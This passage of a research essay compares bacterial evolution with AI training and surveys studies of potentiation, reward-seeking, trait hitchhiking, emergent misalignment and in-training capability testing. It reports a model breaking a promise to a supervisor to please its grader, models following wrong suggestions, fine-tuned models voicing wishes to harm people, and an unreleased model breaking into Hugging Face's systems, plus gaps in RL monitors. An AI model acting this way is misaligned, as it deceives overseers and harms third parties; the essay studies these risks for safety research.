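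Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness by giving both copies the same data in the same order. They then slightly changed the weights of one copy. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different regions. The same small changes had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete, and after the halfway point only very large changes still separated the copies. Larger batches and a longer warm-up made the copies more stable, while the Adam optimizer made them less stable.

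These results are only weak evidence that everything important about a model is settled early. The classifiers learned their task whichever region they ended in, so the barrier doesn't show whether a rare capability would appear. Kwok and colleagues also note that two networks with no barrier between them can give different answers on individual examples.

Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable. They fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and on two of the five tasks, copies from the last checkpoint diverged the most. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on grade-school maths. A model that is stable under its current training can therefore become sensitive again when the training changes, which matters because language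 models are trained in several stages.

### Reinforcement learning from successive checkpoints

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring potentiation in a language model. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and started separate reinforcement learning runs from checkpoints along the way. In these runs, they gave the model maths problems and rewarded it when its final answer was right. They continued each run until performance levelled off, so later checkpoints did not get less reinforcement learning than earlier ones.

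Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised the share of grade-school problems the model solved on the first try from about 2% to about 18%. But at earlier checkpoints, including this one, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed. Bansal and colleagues compare a successful run and a failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint. Both earned nearly identical rewards on the training problems, but the model in the failed run barely improved on new problems and became less likely to solve them within 32 attempts. This failure no longer occurred at 10 billion tokens.

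A rise in *P* would look like a change from unreliable to reliable success. But Bansal and colleagues did not report how many seeds succeeded at each checkpoint, so *P* cannot be estimated from their results. For the early checkpoints, their main graphs show the favourable seeds. This is a sensible way to show what reinforcement learning can achieve, but it leaves out the failures that must be counted in a replay.

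They also found that checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning generally scored higher after it. Ordinary test performance may therefore be an easy way to predict the result, at least for a skill the model already has in weak form.

The gain from reinforcement learning can shrink even as the final score rises. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compared models that had seen different amounts of difficult material in pretraining. When models had limited exposure to problems of seven to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised success on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points, with 128 attempts allowed per problem. Models with more exposure reached higher final scores, but reinforcement learning added less. A researcher who plotted only the gain from each checkpoint could therefore see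 a decline while the chance of reaching a fixed score was still rising.

### The same intervention at four stages of one run

Checkpoints can also show how a model's response to the same further training changes over a run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. A reward-seeking model tends to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores answers in reinforcement learning. This is hard to detect because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

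Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other set reversed the preferences. If *R*₁ is how often the model does something when the grader is supposed to prefer it, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when the other party is, the measure of reward-seeking is

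gap = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. For each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 models, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap rose during the run whenever the grader was one of the two authorities, but changed comparatively little in other conflicts, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

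The largest reported change involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

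Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better and found that this did not account for the results. The small change in conflicts without a grader also counts against that explanation. How far the finding generalises is less certain, because all four checkpoints come from one run and the error bars reflect repeated tests of the fine-tuned models, not repeated reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that reward-seeking increased in that run, but not how often the same training would produce it if OpenAI restarted from the early checkpoint.

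Further training can also override differences between models' histories. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models with different pretraining data on three narrow sets of harmful or reckless advice. All four became broadly misaligned on every set, including those that had behaved much better beforehand. In Blount and colleagues' terms, this is a historical difference experiment, and the models resemble the bacteria that converged after moving to maltose. Short, strong interventions therefore call for care, because one that makes every checkpoint behave the same way will not reveal how the checkpoints differed.

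### Rewards that change how fast a model learns

Potentiation can also appear as a difference in speed. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) made pairs of identical copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. In a simple game, each copy answered A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for a particular sequence of answers. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The design comes from experiments in which two animals received the same electric shocks but only one could stop them.

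After 64 updates, Schulz discarded the optimizer state and trained both copies in each pair on a new version of the game. The copies that had controlled their rewards improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward. The advantage also appeared with eight other starting checkpoints and with a model about three times as large.

The copies with control had also practised different answers from the copies without it, which could explain much of the advantage. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore wrote the answers in advance, so that both copies in each pair trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. Only one copy's rewards depended on the answers, and that copy learned the next task faster in all 16 pairs.

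Ordinary tests would not have revealed the advantage. On two of the four target sequences in the first experiment, the copies with control performed worse than their twins at first, then overtook them within four updates. Similarly, among the *E. coli* lineages that Woods and colleagues replayed, the eventual losers were fitter than the eventual winners when they were sampled. Both kinds of copy reached about the same performance after 16 updates, so comparing only the final results would not have revealed a difference.

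Schulz forecast the advantage from the weights, without training the copies on the new task. When a network's weights change slightly, its outputs change roughly in proportion, and a table called the Jacobian records how much each output changes with each weight. Schulz used it to simulate the new training. The predicted advantages ranged from 3.1 to 5.4 points across the four targets, and the actual ones from 3.3 to 5.4. When both twins had the same Jacobian in the simulation, almost all of the advantage disappeared.

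A forecast like this would take far less compute than 20 reruns. But the approximation suits short training that changes the weights only slightly, and it may fail for a capability that requires a new internal mechanism. The evidence so far comes from small models playing artificial games.

### Exact repetition, chosen data and edited weights

Unlike thawed bacteria, a small network can repeat its training exactly. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), the researchers reran networks on 200 artificial sets of facts at each of three network depths, using the original seeds. The reruns reproduced the stored test scores exactly and let the researchers take new measurements. Someone surprised by a jump between two checkpoints could likewise repeat that part of the run and save every step.

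Exact repetition is harder in larger systems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small reinforcement learning study, warns that standard software can produce different results even with a fixed seed. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* does not claim that its distributed training is exactly repeatable. The results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that small computational differences probably matter most at the very start of training, when altering one weight is enough to change the result.

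Researchers can also remove chosen data, but if the model has already been trained on it, they have to restart from before that point, which may mean starting over. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this approach to keep hazardous biology text out of pretraining. Their models were also slow to acquire the missing knowledge later, resisting up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it. Removing the text therefore changed both the models' knowledge and what further training could easily add.

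The timing of data can matter too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, adding safety data from the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. The data included refusals and harmful passages rewritten with warnings. Under ordinary sampling, the pretrained models were safest when the data was added after 20% or 60%. Adding it from the start worked better with a method of generating text that avoids continuations the model associates with unsafe content. But an earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment does not isolate timing. It also seems to have used only one training run for each starting time.

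A checkpoint replay could isolate the effect of particular documents more cleanly. The researcher would restart 20 copies with those documents left in the remaining training data and 20 with neutral replacements of the same length, keeping everything else the same. The difference in success rates would show how much the documents mattered from that point on. This would be an engineered replay in Ferguson and Lalejini's sense.

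Researchers can engineer other replays by editing weights. Biologists can edit genes too, but they cannot hold every later mutation fixed. With a network, a researcher can change one component and then train the edited and unedited copies on identical data. Most transplants in earlier studies tested only what the edited model could do immediately, but testing potentiation requires further training. A researcher could, for example, put a mature previous-token head into an early checkpoint and see whether induction heads then form sooner or in more copies. If nothing changes, the head may be a useful warning sign without being what limits the capability.

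Edits also need a control. Some ways of rescaling a network's weights leave its outputs the same but change how fast it learns, so Schulz put all copies on a common scale before the new task. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake a side effect of the edit for potentiation.

### No measurement yet for a dangerous capability

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured potentiation for a dangerous capability. That would require rerunning training from at least two checkpoints and measuring how often the reruns succeed on a test of a skill such as finding and exploiting software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues studied hazardous knowledge but compared models trained on different data from the start, not reruns from successive checkpoints. Bansal and colleagues used successive checkpoints but tested school maths and reported no success rates. The o3 experiment measured a worrying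 tendency at several stages but did not estimate how likely further training was to produce it.

Reward hacking in small models would be a practical place to start, although it is a behaviour rather than a dangerous capability. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, models with 0.6 billion parameters began to hack at different times in repeated runs of the same setup. Researchers could restart such runs from several checkpoints and count how many reruns reach a set level of hacking by a fixed step. Each rerun would take so little compute that they could do far more than 20 per checkpoint.

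## Does the comparison between evolution and training hold?

Until someone replays training for a dangerous capability, the worry that one could surface as growth on citrate did rests partly on an analogy. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In evolution, a new trait can appear suddenly, in only one of several identical populations, after changes that nobody noticed.
2. AI training shares the features of evolution that cause this pattern.
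3. So dangerous capabilities may appear in the same way during training.

Even if both premises are true, the argument supports only the "may". It cannot tell a developer how likely such an event is.

### How typical the citrate trait is

The LTEE and the Avida replays show that such traits can arise, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Cit+ is famous because it was an exception among many parallel changes, and the Idaho group made it common by selecting for it directly.

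Developers usually train directly for what they want. A developer who rewards a model for finding software flaws is in much the same position as the Idaho group, and should expect most runs to gain the skill if the model is large enough. The LTEE is a better guide to capabilities that training does not target, such as recognising when a conversation is a test, because growing on citrate would have helped the bacteria but they could always survive without it.

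### Waiting for a mutation and following a gradient

Cit+ evolved late partly because the right duplication had to happen by accident, in a cell whose earlier mutations made it useful. Pretraining does not depend on such accidents, because it calculates the gradient for every weight at once, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. Mutation and selection work only by trial and error, which would need at least one test per weight to find the same gradient. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* draws the same contrast between gradient descent and dog breeding, in which breeders have to wait generations for a useful mutation.

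An ability can still come late in pretraining, because the gradient towards it may be very weak at first, as in Barak's networks. But the delay is more predictable than it would be if the ability depended on a rare accident. When an event has the same small chance of happening at every step, it happens almost at once in some runs and takes several times longer than average in others. Howe's 30 transformers all learned to continue repeated patterns between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If this had depended on a rare accident that takes 6,500 steps on average, each run would have had about a 10% chance of landing in that range, and the chance of all 30 doing so would have been about 1 in 10³⁰.

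Selection also follows a gradient, so the contrast with training is easy to overstate. Stillwell (2026), in *A finite-population bound on the selection limit*, restates a result by Akin and Shahshahani that selection among existing variants moves a population up the gradient of average fitness. The result uses a measure of distance in which a variant's going from 1% to 2% of the population counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that under a handful of assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, and that neural network training is a much more efficient way to calculate that gradient. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, analyse selection as a learning process, derive limits on its efficiency and test them in experiments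 with *E. coli*.

These results suggest that evolution and training are similar once a variant exists. They explain less about Cit+, where much of the delay came before there was a variant that could last. An expected change is also an average over many possible histories. If one flask in twelve evolves Cit+, the average flask is one-twelfth Cit+, which doesn't describe any of the twelve.

A training run has one set of weights, while a bacterial population contains hundreds of millions of separate genomes. Two helpful mutations in different LTEE cells cannot combine, so one lineage has to outcompete the other. Leon and colleagues think early Cit+ cells were outcompeted this way. In training, the gradients from different examples add up in the same weights, so the network can learn grammar without losing arithmetic unless the two interfere. *Genes did misalignment first* calls recombination,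 the mixing of genes from two parents, the biggest difference between biological inheritance and gradient descent. For the LTEE that difference is reversed, because only the network can combine improvements.

The comparison holds much better for the importance of earlier changes. Switching on *citT* helped or harmed a cell depending on which mutations it already had, and an induction head is useless without a head that attends to the previous token. This kind of dependence can arise in any system whose parts work together, whether its changes come from mutations or from gradients. Hidden preparation therefore has the same cause in pretraining as in evolution, although the main causes of rarity in evolution don't apply to pretraining.

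Supervised fine-tuning is the stage least like the LTEE. The developer supplies examples of the desired behaviour, much as Leon and colleagues inserted a working copy of *citT* instead of waiting for one to evolve. By this stage, even random changes to the weights are often useful. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that the region around a pretrained model's weights is dense with versions of the model that specialise in many different tasks. It proposes a training method that makes random changes to the weights, checks which ones help, and combines the predictions of the resulting models. The LTEE populations did not have so many ways to evolve citrate use. Fine-tuning can still produce traits that nobody put in the examples, as emergent misalignment shows.

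### Why reinforcement learning is closer to evolution

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviours that the model produces, just as selection can only spread mutations that have occurred, so it again matters how long a useful behaviour takes to appear. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model produce several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

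*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Beam, a model whose reinforcement learning involved more than 100 million attempts. A single LTEE flask produces nearly five times as many new cells every day. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt would turn up about 100 times in 100 million attempts. If the chance were one in a billion, the behaviour would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all.

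A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning therefore has a large effect on what it can become. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer process, in which differences between starting models shape what reinforcement learning amplifies. This is close to potentiation. Pretraining or fine-tuning could raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a billion to one in a million. Ordinary tests would not detect the change, but reinforcement learning would be far more likely to find the behaviour.

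Once a behaviour has earned some reward, it can spread much as a fitter variant does. Biologists describe competition between types with the replicator equation

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

where *x* is a type's share of the population, *f* is its fitness and *f̄* is the average fitness. With two types of constant fitness, this gives the S-shaped curve of logistic growth. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) compares an infinite population, whose members copy successful neighbours, with one agent learning by a simple rule called Cross learning. On average, both follow the replicator equation. For the agent, *x* is the probability of choosing an action, so one learner can behave like a whole population. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019) credits Börgers and Sarin with deriving the equation from Cross's model in 1997, for small payoffs.

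Only some learning rules match the equation, as *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out. Consider the plainest policy-gradient rule, which follows the gradient of the average reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, each with its own logit, and the better one earns *d* more reward. If its probability is *p* and the learning rate is η, a small step changes *p* on average by

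Δ*p* = 2η*d* × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The replicator equation has *p*(1 − *p*) here, without the squares. The extra factor of *p* reflects the need to sample an answer before learning from it. With the squares, a behaviour takes ten times as long to go from one in a million to one in 100,000 as it does to go from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Under the replicator equation's logistic growth, both increases take the same time. A rare behaviour could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a rare mutant would, and then become common more abruptly.

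A large language model produces all its answers from the same weights and does not have a separate logit for each complete answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning can collapse onto too few strategies, derives an equation for this more realistic case. An answer's probability still changes in proportion to its current value, but the change also depends on how strongly learning from one answer affects another. Rewarding one answer can therefore make a related answer more likely before the model has ever produced it. In the flasks, by contrast, one cell's success on glucose does not give another cell the ability to use citrate.

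The units that compete inside the model are also harder to identify than bacterial lineages. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses an existing proposal to treat them as cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the model does and can gain or lose influence through selection. This description may be useful, but cognitive patterns are far harder to count than cells.

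Small differences in what a model samples during training can lead to very different finished models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a two-billion-parameter model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The finished models ranged from one that professed love for the universe to one that wrote strings of hyphenated words. But Zhong calls the work a toy project, and each model chose its own rewards, so the runs had no fixed target in common. Runs of ordinary reinforcement learning should usually vary less.

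The resemblance matters more now than it did when reinforcement learning was a short final stage of training. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance, and large runs cover about a million environments (tasks or simulated settings in which the model acts).

### Traits that nobody rewarded

Like the *gltA* mutation's usefulness for citrate, some traits spread in reinforcement learning as side effects. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to track the average value of a trait in a population. If *T* is the average level of a trait in a model's answers, one training step changes it by

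Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω*Δ*s*)

where *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The first term measures selection. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and a step makes each polite answer 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, and the share of polite answers rises from 50% to 55%, whether or not anyone meant to reward politeness. The second term covers changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for anything a reader can judge from the answer alone.

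In the main experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions after reading another person's suggested answer. It earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model did not learn to follow them. When they were right 50% of the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the tests, and at 75% and 90%, two runs in three did. Guessing among the four options is right 25% of the time, so following suggestions that were right more often than that was a shortcut. A control model trained without suggestions learned the arithmetic and got 99% of the test questions right.

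This is a good small example of an unrewarded trait that appears in some runs and not others, although three runs per setting give only a rough estimate of the odds. The Price equation matched the measured changes closely, but it requires the model's probabilities from both before and after each step, so it can account for changes only after they happen, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

Forecasting requires a theory of which traits training will favour. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it in several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies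 that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If training covers a thousand environments equally, a trick that works in only one can earn reward in at most a thousandth of attempts, while working out what the grader wants could earn reward in all of them. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Even when reward-seeking starts out very rare, it comes to dominate by the end of training if the environments are varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

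The evidence from language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one run of OpenAI's o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this by comparing checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. Olmo 3's training may have been too narrow to produce the effect, but differences between the models or in the details of the test could also explain the result. To test the effect of variety directly, researchers could train copies of one checkpoint on different numbers of environments, using the same total computation for each.

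### The published debate

Most published arguments about evolution and AI concern human intelligence, not bacteria. Some writers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden large jump in AI capabilities. They point out that evolution improved brains slowly, and that human learning and culture then advanced enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Training might likewise build something inside a model that learns much faster than training does.

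Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a specific cause and should not be expected to recur in AI training. In Pope's account, animals learned a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it was lost when they died, until humans began passing on knowledge through culture. Pope sees no comparable loss for AI training to overcome. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of this history misleading. Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the logic instead, arguing that explaining one event in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A comment under the response defends Pope's reasoning, arguing that when two processes have completely different causes, the outcome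 of one should not change expectations about the other.

Pope's specific objection does not affect the LTEE, because its bacteria have no human-like culture to discover. The demand for a shared cause is still reasonable. The dependence of later changes on earlier ones meets that demand at every stage of training, but the long wait for a mutation does not meet it in pretraining.

A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, accepts that gradient descent and natural selection differ but considers the differences irrelevant. The character argues that human evolution is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. That is a good reason to study it, but with only one case, nobody can tell which of its features mattered. The LTEE is a much more modest example, but it has twelve populations, and researchers can replay their evolution.

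*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training resembles breeding more than natural selection, because people choose both the environment and the goal. This correction is fair and fits the Idaho experiments well. But choosing the goal does not rule out side effects. Soubki and colleagues mention Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations even though he bred them only for tameness.

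*The evolution argument sucks* goes further, arguing that researchers no longer need the analogy because they can study AI systems directly. Similarly, someone estimating a war's casualties should not rely on the average for past wars when they have information about that war. A commenter replies that the underlying concern never depended on evolution, which is just one illustration of it. The concern is that knowing a system scores well in training doesn't tell us how it achieves those scores or how it will behave in new situations.

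Experiments on neural networks already provide better evidence about sudden capabilities than the analogy with evolution does. Studies of BERT, addition and induction heads show that networks can change abruptly, differ between runs and build components in advance. Biology can still suggest hypotheses that few people would otherwise think to test. For example, a capability might become less likely for a while before it becomes more likely, just as switching on *citT* in the bacteria became harmful before it became useful.

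How much of the comparison holds depends on the stage of training:

| Feature of the LTEE | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait has to wait for a rare accident | No | No | Yes, if the model rarely produces the behaviour |
| The effect of a change depends on earlier changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful changes compete and cannot combine | Mostly no | Mostly no | Partly: answers compete for probability but share weights |
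| A rare variant spreads along an S-shaped curve | Only in the probabilities of tokens | Only in the probabilities of tokens | Under some learning rules; more abruptly under others |
| Traits spread that nobody selected for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs with the same start can end differently | For some skills | For some skills | Yes, at least in small models |
| Nobody chooses the goal | No | No | No |

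## Testing for dangerous capabilities during training

In 2023 and 2024, the leading AI companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities at fixed intervals. Anthropic and OpenAI have since dropped those intervals, and Google DeepMind now promises to test "regularly" instead.

### What the companies and the EU require

The early rules were based on effective compute, the computation spent on training adjusted for improvements in method. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and also every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

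In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three months to six and dropped the buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In its log of policy updates, Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved "more smoothly with scale", but thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

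The version in force since July 2026 sets no interval or numerical margin for tests during training. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover released models, and models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If Anthropic finds such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Neither rule covers a checkpoint that nobody has put to use, even inside the company.

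OpenAI's first framework had the shortest testing interval. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary of it, the company planned to test at least once per doubling of effective compute, after fine-tuning the model for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, risk assessment "may take place" during development, while the main tests come before deployment. The newer framework calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. It also describes a useful precaution OpenAI has taken, which is to treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out.

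During testing in the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At about the same time, OpenAI found that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models at that level during development as well as at release.

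*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold. The company now requires monitoring in reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

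A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has thus moved from periodic testing towards continuous monitoring, at least in reinforcement learning. But its monitors look for a model's actions, such as gaining unauthorised access or stealing data, so they can miss a capability that the model has but has not yet used.

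Google DeepMind started in 2024 with the widest testing interval, one test for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In version 2.0 of its framework, it dropped these numbers but kept early-warning tests with an alert threshold. It also planned to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

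The European Union's rules are the closest thing to a legal requirement. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the timetable as lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" early on, and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. The code sets no numerical interval between trigger points.

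### Smooth trends between models, sharp changes within a run

The best public evidence on the growth of dangerous capabilities compares finished models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold per year. At that rate, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports.

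This trend has been regular enough to be useful for planning, but it has become steeper. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, put the new rate at about tenfold per year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure does not yet show a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers train directly for those skills, and a computer can easily check the answers, so capabilities that nobody trains for may follow a different course.

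A smooth trend across releases is weak evidence of smooth progress within a training run. The time horizon is an average over many tasks, and companies choose which checkpoint to release, so the public sees only one or a few points from each run.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a sharp change within single training runs. They fine-tuned open models from three families on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, and then asked them about unrelated subjects. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, with some expressing a wish to harm people. About 99% of all answers were coherent, compared with 67% for earlier such models, so the misalignment was not just a sign of a damaged model. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

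To find out when it arose, they reduced the fine-tuning to the smallest change they could. They froze the model and trained one addition to one of its weight matrices *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *b aᵀ*

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers. The network measures how strongly its activity points along *a*, and adds that much of *b* to the output. Because *b* is a single direction, the researchers could plot how it turned during training, and they found that it turned sharply within a short stretch of steps. When they amplified the addition at successive checkpoints, misaligned answers became much more common over about the same stretch. They found a matching change in behaviour at every model size they studied.

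Turner and colleagues chose data that would produce misalignment, and a short fine-tuning run is far more concentrated than ordinary training, so misalignment may not appear as quickly in ordinary training. Their result still shows that an unwanted trait can develop in a small part of a run. It is also consistent with the misalignment monitor's median warning of zero steps.

No comparable public record follows a dangerous capability through the checkpoints of a leading model, but OpenAI has published the dates of its judgements about Astra. It decided on 7 August that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September it had enough evidence to conclude that the model did. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI spent the weeks between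 the two dates on further tests, so the dates reveal little about how fast the capability grew. They show that establishing that a model has a capability takes time, during which training may continue.

### How far apart the tests can be

Suppose a capability becomes detectable after an amount of training *C*₁ and dangerous after *C*₂, and that each test comes at *q* times the training of the one before. In the worst case, a test just misses the first signs and the next comes at almost *qC*₁. If the developer also needs the run to grow by no more than a factor *d* while it responds, the tests give enough warning when

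*q* × *d* ≤ *C*₂/*C*₁

Anthropic's original numbers fit this rule. With tests at every fourfold increase and a sixfold buffer, the run could grow by another factor of 1.5 before reaching the dangerous level. But nobody knows *C*₂/*C*₁ for a capability that has not appeared before. If the rise is sharp, the ratio may be close to 1.

In Howe's experiments on small transformers, the capability arrived at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so a test could give warning only if it fell in the window between those two steps. The table applies the companies' original testing intervals to a window of that size, assuming that its position is random and that effective compute grows in proportion to steps.

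| Original interval | Tests after one at 10% of the run | Chance that a test falls in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 20%, 40% and 80% | 25% |
| 4× (Anthropic) | 40% | 13% |
| 6× (Google DeepMind) | 60% | 10% |

These intervals were suited to comparing one generation of models with the next, but they leave long gaps within a run. Under the fourfold rule, a developer who tests at 40% of the run has no further test due before it ends. Catching every window of this width between 10% and 100% of the run would take about 14 tests, which is manageable if they are automated.

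In reinforcement learning, the number of attempts in each test matters as well as how often tests are run. A test with 300 attempts has a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and one with 3,000 attempts has the same chance of catching it at 0.1%. If the behaviour spreads logistically with a 10% advantage per step, it takes 46 steps to go from 1% to 50%, and 69 steps from 0.1%, so ten times as many attempts give only 23 more steps of warning. Under the simplest policy-gradient rule, in which rare behaviours grow much more slowly at first, the same increase makes the warning about nine times as long. Large models follow neither equation exactly, but plotting how known behaviours, such as familiar reward hacks, spread in past runs would take little effort and show which is closer.

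More frequent testing takes staff time as well as computation. Anthropic dropped its three-month testing interval because it forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over developing better methods. Good tests are also taking more work to build. If two skilled people each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours, establishing the human baseline alone takes 3,200 hours. A sensible compromise is to run small automated tests at every saved checkpoint and slower, more thorough ones when a score changes unexpectedly. The EU's lighter tests at trigger points could work this way if developers place the points close enough together.

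### Fine-tuning as a measure of distance

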